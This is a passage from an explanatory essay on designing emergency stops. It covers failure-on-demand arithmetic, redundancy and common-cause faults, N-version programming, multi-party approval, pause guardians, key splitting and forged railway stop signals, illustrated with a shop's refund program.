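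A remote stop for software cannot be completely isolated, because it has to receive the order to stop, but its designer can restrict what it accepts. If the channel carries only the stop command, an intruder who takes over the channel can cause a false stop but cannot restart the program or rewrite the stop mechanism. The shop should also let the refund program read the "refunds on" setting but not change it. Otherwise, a fault or an intruder in the program could turn refunds back on.

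### What separation costs

A separate stop channel costs money to build and maintain, and because people rarely use its equipment and code, faults can stay hidden until an emergency. Joyner and colleagues use this argument against a special system for urgent software updates. They recommend running the everyday update system at full speed instead, because its users already know that it works.

Manufacturers can also consider an extra safeguard unnecessary. Before the Therac-25's sixth accident, a clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock to check the current in the machine's electron gun. Leveson and Turner report that the manufacturer, AECL, called the interlock redundant, but the machine's other users disagreed.

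Safety engineers reply that the separate part can be small. IEC advises limiting the safety system to actions needed to prevent the hazard, because a larger system makes it harder to show that the stop will work. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, also prefers simple technology to complex. A circuit that cuts the beam after one excessive pulse has far fewer ways to fail than the software that runs a whole treatment.

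Separation can also save work, because plants change their ordinary control systems much more often than their safety systems. If both run on one controller, engineers have to make sure that each change to the control system leaves the safety system intact. The 61508 Association accepts that a common controller may have advantages in some circumstances, but says it may require significant additional technical and organisational measures.

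Unfamiliar code is a harder problem, and the remedy is regular use. Joyner and colleagues accept that a company may need a special emergency route for when normal access is completely broken, but they want staff to practise with it at set intervals and the route to resemble the everyday tools as closely as possible.

The two positions are compatible if the everyday route handles most emergencies and a small independent one covers the rest. The shop's engineers could use the kill switch for ordinary faults and arrange for the bank to block all refunds when an authorised person telephones. The bank's block would not depend on the shop's servers, network or login system. It would also delay every legitimate refund, so the shop would use it only when the kill switch had failed. The shop would need an agreement with the bank and an occasional test call to keep the block ready.

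## How likely is a stop to work when it is called for?

The shop now has two ways to halt its refunds, the kill switch and the bank's block, and either could already have failed when an engineer needs it. Safety engineers for process plants express this risk as a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Lundteigen and Rausand derive it for faults that occur at random and stay hidden in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*.

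### One channel

Suppose a channel develops hidden dangerous faults at a constant rate λ. Such a fault sets off no alarm, so it remains until an emergency or a proof test reveals it. Let *T* be the time between tests, and assume that every test finds every fault and that repairs leave the channel as good as new.

Right after a test, the channel works. After a time *t*, the chance that it has died is 1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, which is almost exactly λ*t* while λ*t* is small. The chance therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λ*T*, then drops back to zero at the next test. An emergency may come at any point on that line, so the useful figure is the average height:

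probability of failure on demand ≈ (1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

With λ = 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour (one fault in about 114 years) and a yearly test (*T* = 8,760 hours), λ*T* is 0.00876, and the channel fails on about 4.4 in 1,000 demands. It has an undetected fault for an average of 38 hours a year. These hours come in rare, long outages, since the channel works for decades before a test finds a fault that has been there for six months on average.

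IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these probabilities into its four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the ranges for systems that seldom have to act:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | How much it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
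| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The single channel in the example falls in the range for level 2. The calculation covers only random hardware faults, not design mistakes.

### A second channel, and what it shares with the first

Adding a second, identical channel that can also stop the system alone creates what engineers call a 1-out-of-2 design. The stop then fails only if both channels have failed. If they fail independently, the chance of that by time *t* is (λ*t*)², and the average over the year is (λ*T*)²/3. In the example, this average is about 2.6 in 100,000, which would lift the design from level 2 to level 4.

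Squaring the single channel's average would give (λ*T*)²/4, which is too low. Technicians test both channels on the same day, so both are least reliable at the same time, late in the year.

The larger error is the assumption of independence. A common-cause failure, such as sludge that blocks both sensors, disables both channels together. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that a fraction β of all faults hits every channel at once, while the rest strike separately. A second channel does nothing against the shared faults, so they count as if there were only one channel with a fault rate of βλ:

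probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

If β is 5%, separate faults contribute about 2.3 in 100,000 and shared faults about 22 in 100,000. The total is about 24 in 100,000, which is more than nine times the figure for independent channels and meets only level 3.

Adding a third identical channel would reduce the chance of failure only from 2.4 to 2.2 in 10,000, because it would almost eliminate the contribution from separate faults but leave the shared faults. Even with ten channels, the chance would still be 2.2 in 10,000. Testing the original two channels every six months would reduce it to 1.2 in 10,000, provided the tests also reveal shared faults. Halving β would reduce it to 1.3 in 10,000.

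The result therefore depends mainly on β, which is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. The 61508 Association observes that engineers typically use the most conservative value without properly evaluating their own system. The resulting estimate is cautious, but it doesn't reflect anything the designer did to separate the channels.

### Two out of three

In a 1-out-of-2 arrangement, either channel can halt the plant by mistake, so false stops are twice as common as with one channel. If both channels have to agree, false stops almost disappear, but one dead channel prevents a real stop.

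Under M-out-of-N voting, the stop takes effect when at least M of N channels call for it. The table compares four arrangements, using the same λ, *T* and β and three further assumptions: each channel raises a false alarm once in ten years, technicians clear it within a day, and 5% of false alarms affect all channels at once. The false-stop formulas come from *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020).

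| Arrangement | Failure on demand, independent channels | In the example | With 5% shared faults | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λ*T*/2 | 4.4 in 1,000 | 4.4 in 1,000 | One in 10 years |
| 1-out-of-2 | (λ*T*)²/3 | 2.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 10,000 | One in 5 years |
| 2-out-of-2 | λ*T* | About 9 in 1,000 | About 9 in 1,000 | One in about 200 years |
| 2-out-of-3 | (λ*T*)² | 7.7 in 100,000 | 2.9 in 10,000 | One in about 200 years |

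The 2-out-of-3 arrangement is popular because two working channels can still order a stop if the third is dead, and can outvote it if it raises a false alarm. If the channels are independent, 2-out-of-3 fails on demand three times as often as 1-out-of-2, because losing any of three pairs of channels disables it. Shared faults narrow that gap, and 2-out-of-3 causes about one-fortieth as many false stops as 1-out-of-2.

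The table slightly understates the probability that a 2-out-of-3 stop will fail. A shared fault has to disable only two of the three channels to defeat the stop, so IEC 61508 multiplies β by 1.5 for this arrangement. That raises the probability of failure to about 3.9 in 10,000, which is still within level 3.

False stops can also make a plant less safe. Ye points out that operators who lose trust in a safety function may bypass it, sometimes permanently, and that every unnecessary restart is another chance for human error. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false stops for each safety function. Neither it nor IEC 61508 gives a formula for calculating the rate.

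Repairs can undo much of the benefit of extra channels. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a 1-out-of-2 system with the same λ and *T* in which each repair takes a month. If technicians disconnect both channels during the repair and the plant keeps running, this adds 1.5 in 1,000 to the probability of failure on demand, more than 50 times the contribution from hidden faults. Technicians can avoid most of the added risk by leaving the healthy channel connected, and all of it by shutting the plant down.

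### The whole chain

A stop works only if its sensors, logic and final element all work, so their probabilities of failure add up. The 61508 Association works through the example of a function that shuts off a pipeline when the pressure gets too high. A controller with duplicated processors triggers the shutoff when at least two of three sensors detect high pressure, and either of two valves can stop the flow.

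| Part | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Three pressure sensors | 3.4 in 10,000 |
| Controller | 2 in 1,000,000 |
| Two valves | 10.5 in 10,000 |
| Whole function | 14 in 10,000 |

The valves account for three-quarters of the total. A perfect controller would make no visible difference.

These figures assume that the yearly tests find every dangerous fault. If the tests miss 15% of the dangerous valve faults and smaller shares of the others, the association's total rises to 34 in 10,000.

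Anything that all the channels depend on also adds its full probability of failure to the total. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a power supply. The device that counts the votes is another example, unless the designer duplicates it too.

### Two breakers at Salem

On 25 February 1983, two trip breakers stuck at the Salem reactor. They were in a 1-out-of-2 arrangement, meaning that opening either one would have shut the reactor down.

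The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the event, used a model in which the first breaker fails on 1.5 in 1,000 demands and, when it does, the second also fails 19% of the time. Both therefore fail on about 2.8 in 10,000 demands. If the breakers failed independently, both would fail on about 2 in a million demands, so the dependence between them makes a double failure more than 100 times as likely.

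The breakers had the same design and the same history of neglect. Dircks (1983) told the NRC's commissioners in *Salem Restart Evaluation* that the plant had had no preventive maintenance programme for them since they were installed. A breaker on Salem's second reactor failed a test in August 1982, and one failed to open in a real shutdown the following January. Technicians then cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the tripping devices on the first reactor's breakers as well. The work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so nobody reviewed its quality, and the technicians did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations.

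Both breakers worked on 20 February but failed on 22 February. Nobody noticed the failure, so staff began restarting the reactor with neither breaker able to open automatically. After the breakers failed again, questions from NRC inspectors led staff to re-examine the computer printout from 22 February, and on 26 February they discovered the earlier failure. The NRC had sent reactor operators notices about closely related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981.

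In July 1983 the NRC's research director sent a paper on reactor trip systems to Dircks, the agency's executive director for operations. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)* (Minogue, 1983) accepted that these systems might give adequate protection against several random, independent failures, but said they remained vulnerable to failures with a common cause. A reactor's trip system was called on about ten times a year. The paper recommended new equipment at an estimated cost of $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant.

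The NRC issued the resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in June 1984. Its current text, eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, requires every pressurised-water reactor to have equipment that is "diverse" from the trip system, meaning of a different kind. If the rods fail to drop, this equipment must start the emergency water supply to the steam generators and shut off the turbine. It must also be independent of the trip system from the sensor's output to the final device.

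Reactors built by Combustion Engineering and by Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, diverse way to cut power to the control rods. The NRC's staff proposed extending this requirement to Westinghouse plants, which include Salem, because of the failures there, but the rule still did not cover them in August 2026. Westinghouse plants did have to make the shunt-trip change, but it left them with the same two breakers.

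At an NRC meeting, W. Kerr questioned how the proposed second, diverse trip system would fix the problem, since the agency's own task force had traced the Salem failure to poor maintenance and poor management. A plant that neglects one kind of breaker may well neglect another, but different equipment at least makes it less likely that the same neglect disables both on the same day.

Later records suggest that maintenance and the second tripping device both helped. The NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* used data from 1984 to 1995 to estimate that the automatic system would fail on about 2.2 in 100,000 demands. Common causes accounted for about 95% of this risk, but the breakers contributed only 7%. Almost half came from a pair of identical circuit cards, one in each channel. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant during a shutdown, and staff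 found the fault before restarting. The corresponding NRC studies attributed about 99% of the risk to common causes for Combustion Engineering reactors and an even higher share for Babcock & Wilcox reactors.

A stop button adds little if its signal passes through the part most likely to have failed. The same three studies estimated that a manual trip cuts the probability of failure by about 75% in the Westinghouse design, mainly because the operator's signal bypasses the two circuit cards. For the other manufacturers' designs, the estimated reduction ranged from 13% to 99%, even though the analysts assumed in every case that the operator would fail once in 100 attempts.

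### Do the formulas work for software?

The formulas apply to the servers and network equipment behind a software stop, which break down at random, but not to the program's bugs.

Copies of a program all have the same bugs. Suppose the routine that reads the shop's "refunds off" setting crashes whenever a refund is in Japanese yen. All 40 copies have this bug, so β is 100% and the two-channel formula gives the same result as the one-channel formula. Running the stop program on three servers protects the shop from a broken server but not from a bug in the stop program.

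Bugs also differ from physical wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that duplicating hardware can greatly improve reliability because wear affects each part independently, but that the same conclusion does not automatically hold for design faults in software. The yen bug is present from release but has no effect until the first yen refund arrives. The shop can't infer anything about the bug from the time since the last test, and even a thousand successful tests in dollars won't reveal it. An update can also introduce a new bug the day after a perfect test.

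An emergency may itself create the conditions that trigger a bug in the stop program. If the shop needs to stop because a faulty update has flooded its systems with requests, the stop program may have to run under a load that no one has tested. Its average reliability on ordinary days would then overstate how likely it is to work when the shop needs it.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One possible remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and a majority vote decides the output. Its benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

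In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that examined simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification, which an earlier project had cleared of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases.

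The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases. They compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed a case if any of its 241 results was wrong.

Individually, the programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

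Different students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that the researchers examined were found in programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

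Voting would still have helped. A single version failed in about 700 of the million cases on average. The published counts imply that in an average group of three, two or more versions would have failed in about 37. That is a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of at most 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming can be worthwhile even if it is less reliable than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. The central result is hard to explain as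 chance, because the excess of joint failures is about 100 standard deviations.

A designer can make two versions of a program safer by stopping the system whenever they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if two separately written programs gave different answers. Such a system misses a danger only when both programs are wrong in the same way, but it stops unnecessarily whenever just one is wrong. This suits a railway because a red signal is a safe state.

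Testing cannot easily show how reliable such a system is. Showing with 95% confidence that a stop fails less than once in 100,000 demands takes about 300,000 realistic tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical methods cannot measure the failure rate of life-critical software at all, and that experiments cannot establish that separate versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

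Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made versions cheap enough that people are experimenting with many at once. Versions written by the same model may still fail together, so anyone relying on them needs to repeat Knight and Leveson's test and count how often they do.

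The shop has a better option, because its kill switch and the bank's block work by different mechanisms. Suppose the kill switch fails once in 100 demands and the bank's block once in 20. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 2,000 demands. But if the engineer on duty has to use the same phone to order either one, and that phone is dead one time in 500, the shop's stop fails about once in 400 demands. The dead phone causes four-fifths of those failures, and a second phone on another network would prevent most of them.

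## Who may order a stop, and how many people must agree?

The engineer on duty is also part of the shop's stop mechanism, and may be asleep, mistaken or dishonest. The shop could require a colleague to confirm every stop order. That would prevent some wrongful stops, but it would also delay necessary ones, and block them altogether if the colleague did not answer.

### How a second person approves an action

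Multi-party authorisation is a rule that an action needs the approval of two or more people before it takes effect. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, offers it for a short list of sensitive operations, such as opening a protected backup. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* and AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describe the process:

1. **Request.** An employee who already has permission for the operation tries to carry it out. The service puts it on hold and emails the approvers.
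2. **Independent review.** Each approver signs in to a separate web page, which shows who asked for what, when and from which account. The approver then accepts or rejects the request.
3. **Threshold.** If the rule is three out of five, the operation runs automatically on the third approval, without waiting for the other two people.
4. **Expiry.** The request lapses after 24 hours. An approver who does not answer counts as having rejected it.
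5. **Log.** AWS records all requests and approvals, so that an investigator can later see who agreed to what.

The approval rule itself must also be protected. Once an approval team is active, any change to its members or its threshold needs the team's own approval. In February 2026, AWS also began to require a one-time code, emailed to the approver, with every vote, so that an administrator of the login system cannot reset an approver's password and then vote in that person's name (AWS, 2026).

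*Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of Google's security book, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, gives two reasons to require a second person's approval. A colleague may catch a typing error, and an attacker has to deceive or compromise two people instead of one. Approval helps most when the approver sees a narrow, specific command, because someone who approves general access to a server cannot know what the requester will do there.

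The second person must also be free to refuse. Barrett and colleagues write that the system has little value if nobody can say no. An engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager standing at the desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals.

Multi-party authorisation suits actions that can wait. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* warns that it might not be the best choice for operations that "require immediate execution without delay", and an emergency stop is one of these. A request also lapses if too few approvers respond, which is wrong for a stop because a faulty program would keep running while the approvers slept. The same rule would work well for permission to continue, because the program would halt unless enough people renewed its permission.

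### One person to stop, several to restart

A wrongful stop delays the shop's refunds to customers, while a wrongful restart pays out money that the shop may never recover, so it makes sense to let one person stop the program but require several to restart it. Disabling the stop mechanism should also require several people, as should removing someone from the list of people who may use it. Otherwise a dishonest employee could remove everyone else from the list before doing any harm.

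US rules for offshore oil and gas work, published in the eCFR, give everyone on a platform both the authority and the responsibility to stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives the order must comply immediately. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger is over or never existed, and the decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable. The rules also forbid reprisals. Without that protection, workers might hesitate to order a stop for fear of being blamed if it proved unnecessary.

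### The pause guardian

Some financial programs build the asymmetry into their code. Compound is a lending program on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). Holders of Compound's token vote on changes to the program. In 2019 its developers added a two-day delay to every change, so that users could withdraw their money before a change they disliked took effect. OpenZeppelin (2019), a security company that reviewed the code, noted that the delay would also keep honest administrators from quickly shutting off a faulty function.

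The same update therefore created a "pause guardian", who could act at once. The guardian could halt new deposits, borrowing, transfers and the seizure of collateral from borrowers in trouble, but could not stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money. The first draft also let the guardian lift a pause, but Compound's developers removed that power, so only the administrator could resume a function, with the two-day delay.

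A guardian who can only pause can still do harm. OpenZeppelin pointed out that a dishonest guardian could make risky bets with borrowed money and, if the market moved against them, pause the seizure of collateral to escape the loss. The first draft of the code also let a guardian interfere with the appointment of a successor, so the developers changed it to let only the administrator appoint one.

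The newer version, Compound III, drops the strict asymmetry. According to Compound's *Governance*, the guardian's role now belongs to a multi-signature account, which acts only when enough of its holders sign. Either the guardian or the token-holders' governance system can call the pause function, which can pause or resume each of five activities. One of the five is withdrawals, which the 2019 guardian could not pause. The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets* describes a temporary halt to withdrawals while token-holders voted on a separate proposal to limit the risk of bad debt.

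Gearbox, another lending program, separates the power to pause from the power to unpause. Its *Pausable/Unpausable admin* states that a single account may hold the first, so that it can react quickly, but that a multi-signature account should hold the second.

The risk of letting one person order a stop depends on what else that person can do. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of organisations that run programs by vote, distinguishes a narrow power to pause a program from an unrestricted key that can replace its code. A thief who gets the key can take the money the program holds, while one who gets only the power to pause can freeze it.

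*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collects 705 exploits and other failures of blockchain programs and examines 52 interventions in detail.

| Who could intervene | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| An appointed committee | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
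| A general vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

Decisions take longer as more people take part, but the success rates do not show that slower decisions work better. There were only five general votes, and most of them recovered money that somebody else had already frozen. The comparison is also of little use for judging one person against several, because some of the fixed groups needed more than one signature.

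A program can have both a fast stop and one that requires more people to agree. Liqwid, a lending program in the same study, has a kill switch that its core team can use with one signature to halt its markets within 5 to 15 minutes. A separate guardian group can also pause the program, but needs four signatures.

The authority to stop must also last as long as the danger. Balancer, a trading program, let its team pause each pool of money only for a fixed period after launch, to reassure users that nobody could interfere with it later. When an attacker struck in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools and contained the loss there. The pause period had expired for the older pools, and the attack on them succeeded.

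### When starting is the dangerous act

Launching a US nuclear missile requires more people to agree than restarting the shop's refunds does. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* explains that both members of a two-person crew must turn their keys and switches at the same time to send a "launch vote", and that a launch takes votes from two separate crews. At Delta One, a former launch centre, the key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service.

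One missile crew cannot block an authorised launch on its own, however, because several other launch centres can override it. The Air Force treats a failure to carry out a valid order as a serious danger, whereas the shop can tolerate a few hours without refunds. The low threshold for stopping therefore depends on the system having a safe state that it can reach and stay in. A hospital might reasonably let one nurse halt an infusion pump but require two people to shut down the records of every ward.

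### Five key holders

Suppose five people hold keys to the shop's stop, and the stop takes effect when at least *M* of them agree. If each is reachable with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that enough of them answer is

*P* = Σ<sub>*k*=*M*</sub><sup>5</sup> C(5, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>5−*k*</sup>

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of five. This is the arithmetic of voting among sensors, with people in place of the sensors. The same formula gives the chance of a wrongful stop if *p* is instead the probability that an attacker has gained control of a given holder's key.

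| Holders who must agree | Real stop succeeds if each is reachable 90% of the time | Real stop succeeds if each is reachable 50% of the time | Wrongful stop possible if each key has a 1% chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99999 | 0.97 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.9995 | 0.81 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.50 | 0.00001 |

During working hours, when nearly everyone answers, a threshold of two reduces reliability only slightly and makes a wrongful stop about 50 times less likely. At three in the morning, a threshold of two fails almost one time in five, and a threshold of three fails half the time. The shop can accept those failure rates for a restart, because it can wait until people wake up.

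Requiring more people to agree also delays the stop. Suppose each of five holders takes five minutes on average to respond to an alert and is equally likely to answer in any given minute. The first answer arrives after one minute on average, the second after two and a quarter, and the third after almost four. The faulty refund program makes 240 wrong payments a minute, so requiring three people instead of one would allow about 700 more wrong payments.

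Giving more people the power to order a stop is not always better, because it raises the chance of a wrongful stop. Suppose any one holder can order a stop and each is reachable 90% of the time. With three holders, a needed stop still succeeds with probability 0.999, and the chance of a wrongful stop is 0.030, compared with 0.049 for five holders. With fifty holders, the chance of a wrongful stop would be about 0.39.

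All these figures assume that the holders are independent, but in practice they share many systems. If the service that alerts them is down 1% of the time, a threshold of one fails about once in 100 demands instead of once in 100,000. Barrett and colleagues observe that all the approvers in a large organisation tend to use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that all five are taken over this way, a wrongful stop under the three-person rule becomes about 100 times as likely. To guard against this, Google also requires the person requesting a very risky operation to confirm it on a separate, hardened phone.

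If nobody checks, approvers also become harder to reach over time as they leave the company or stop reading the alerts. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends sending approvers a test request every 90 days.

### Splitting a key so that no one holds it

In the arrangements described so far, a program counts the approvals, and whoever controls that program can ignore the count. Secret sharing instead enforces the threshold mathematically. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not.

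Suppose the key that restarts the refund program is the number 9, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The shop picks a parabola that passes through 9 at *x* = 0 and has otherwise random coefficients, such as

*f*(*x*) = 9 + 4*x* + 2*x*²

and gives each holder one point on it. The arithmetic wraps round at 31, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock, so 39 becomes 8.

| Holder (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
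|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share *f*(*x*) | 15 | 25 | 8 | 26 | 17 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by finding the value of their parabola at *x* = 0. They calculate 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 45 − 75 + 8 = −22, then add 31 to get 9. Holders 2, 3 and 4 instead calculate 6*f*(2) − 8*f*(3) + 3*f*(4) = 164, then subtract 31 five times to get the same key, 9.

Two holders together learn nothing about the key. All 31 possible keys remain equally likely, because for each one, exactly one curve of this form passes through that key and the holders' two points. Real systems use the same method with numbers about 77 digits long, which are too large to guess.

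The key is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the complete key then exists on some computer. Anyone who controls that computer can copy the key and act alone from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In a threshold scheme, each holder uses one share to make a partial signature, and only the partial signatures are combined.

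A toy example shows why this works. Suppose the restart order is the number 5 and the signature is the key times the order. The key is 9, so the signature is 9 × 5 = 45, which wraps round to 14. Holders 1, 2 and 3 multiply their own shares by 5 and get 13, 1 and 9. Combining these with the same multipliers as before gives 3 × 13 − 3 × 1 + 9 = 45, which again wraps round to 14. The holders have produced the correct signature without reconstructing the key on any machine. Anyone could recover the key from this toy signature by dividing by 5. Real schemes do the multiplication with points on an elliptic curve, and nobody has published a practical way to reverse that on ordinary computers. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so that no computer has the whole key even at the start.

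These methods suit the restart better than the stop. If three of the five holders lose their shares, nobody can produce the key, and a stop that depended on it would fail when it was needed. To let any engineer order a stop alone, the shop can give each one a separate key, which also lets the log record who used it.

### Forged stop orders

Making a stop easy to order is of little use if outsiders can order it too. On Polish railways, a "radio-stop" signal activates the emergency brakes of trains that receive it. On 25 and 26 August 2023, saboteurs used this signal to halt more than 20 trains, according to a *Wired* article quoted in Super Punch's *The “cyberattack” on Poland's railway* (2023). The radio system did not encrypt the stop command or check that the sender was entitled to give it. The researcher Lukasz Olejnik told *Wired* that about $30 of equipment was enough to send it.

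The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* reported that the attack paralysed traffic for hours. Police arrested two Polish men, one of them allegedly a police officer, and accused them of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning. According to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023), a cybersecurity website described the incidents as most likely a prank.

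American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last car reports to the locomotive by radio and, as SecurityWeek explains, can also receive a command to apply the brakes at the rear. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described the flaw, CVE-2025-1727, in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025). The only check on a message is a checksum, a number computed from its contents. A checksum reveals accidental transmission errors, but an attacker can compute a correct one for a forged message.

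CISA warns that forged commands could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. Brake failure is the worse danger, because the attacker could then prevent a stop as well as trigger one. CISA rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 on the current severity scale, and as of September 2025 it knew of no attacks that used it. An attacker would have to be nearby to exploit the flaw. The Association of American Railroads is pursuing replacement equipment, and Siemens, one of the makers, says no software fix is currently planned.

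Authentication helps only if the operator keeps it secure. On 5 April 2026, Taiwan's high-speed railway received a general alarm that appeared to come from a maintenance worker's radio. According to 張's *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年* (2026), the control centre's computer automatically forwarded the alarm to nearby drivers, and four of them braked by hand. Prosecutors indicted a 23-year-old student in October (Focus Taiwan, *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains*, 2026). They say that he guessed a handset's identity number and sent the alarm from a radio he had programmed with the railway's settings. Taipei Times (2026) quoted a legislator who said that the student had got past seven layers of verification. The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains* reported that the railway had not changed its cryptographic keys for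 19 years.

The railway's staff handled the alarm sensibly, stopping the trains before the control centre questioned the sender. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the sender gave contradictory answers and broke off contact, and that the company then checked that all its own radios were in place. Service resumed after 20 minutes, and the four trains were delayed by a total of 48 minutes. If the alarm had been real, checking first could have done far more harm than this delay.

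### Checking orders without refusing real ones

Any check on stop orders can reject a genuine one, because a certificate has expired, a clock is wrong or the login service has failed in the same outage. Suppose the shop's check refuses one genuine order in 200. The kill switch already fails 1% of the time for other reasons, so its failure rate rises to about 1.5%. If the shop needs the switch twice a year, the check will block a genuine stop about once in a century. Without a check, a stop command open to the internet would probably attract pranksters within weeks, so the shop should authenticate stop orders. A factory does not need to authenticate the person who presses an emergency stop button, because walls and doors already limit who can reach it.

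Digital signatures make the refund program less likely to refuse a valid stop order. Each copy of the program can keep the engineers' public keys and check a signature itself, even when the login service is down. The shop can also sign a stop order in advance and lock it in a safe, in case nobody can sign a new one when it's needed. A thief who stole the order could use it to stop refunds but not to restart them.

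The designer must still decide what a copy does when it cannot check the signature on a stop order, for instance because its file of public keys is unreadable. A copy should reject an order with a bad signature, since that suggests a forgery, but an unreadable file gives no evidence about the sender. For refunds, it is safer to stop in that case. An attacker could then force a stop by damaging the file, but could do nothing worse that way. If a copy cannot check a restart order, it should stay halted.

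Even perfect authentication does not prevent every malicious stop. A fail-safe system halts when it loses contact, so an attacker can stop it by jamming the radio. Combik, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, points out that losing GSM-R, the digital railway radio, also triggers emergency braking. A GSM-R control point serves many more trains than a forged radio-stop signal can reach, so a single attack on one could halt more trains.

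### When people misuse emergency access

If the authorisation system breaks and refuses everyone, engineers need break-glass access to bypass it. That access is also the easiest way for an insider to evade the rule that several people must approve a restart. Barrett and colleagues advise restricting it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. On networks where a person's location normally gives no extra access, they advise allowing it only from "panic rooms", specific places with additional physical access controls.

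Misuse of emergency access often begins when an engineer bypasses the rules once in a real emergency, then again because the normal route is slow. Eventually, colleagues approve the log entries without reading them. Even careful reviewers may learn little if emergency access opens a general session on a server, because the log may show only that the engineer logged in. Some tools record the commands, but a knowledgeable insider can evade many of them.

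Google has teams review their own use of emergency access, for example at a weekly meeting, because colleagues can tell when someone keeps opening a resource the job does not require. A central group looks for intruders who move between teams, since each team might see only one or two odd events. Engineers also cite an incident or a customer's case, which a program can check against what they opened.

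When people often use break-glass access for the same task, the ordinary tools usually lack a command for it. If the shop's engineers need this emergency access to stop refunds, it also lets them restart refunds, alter the records and switch off the monitoring. A separate command that can only stop refunds would let any engineer act alone without those other powers, and each use would leave a clear entry in the log.

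## How does a stop order reach every copy of a distributed program?

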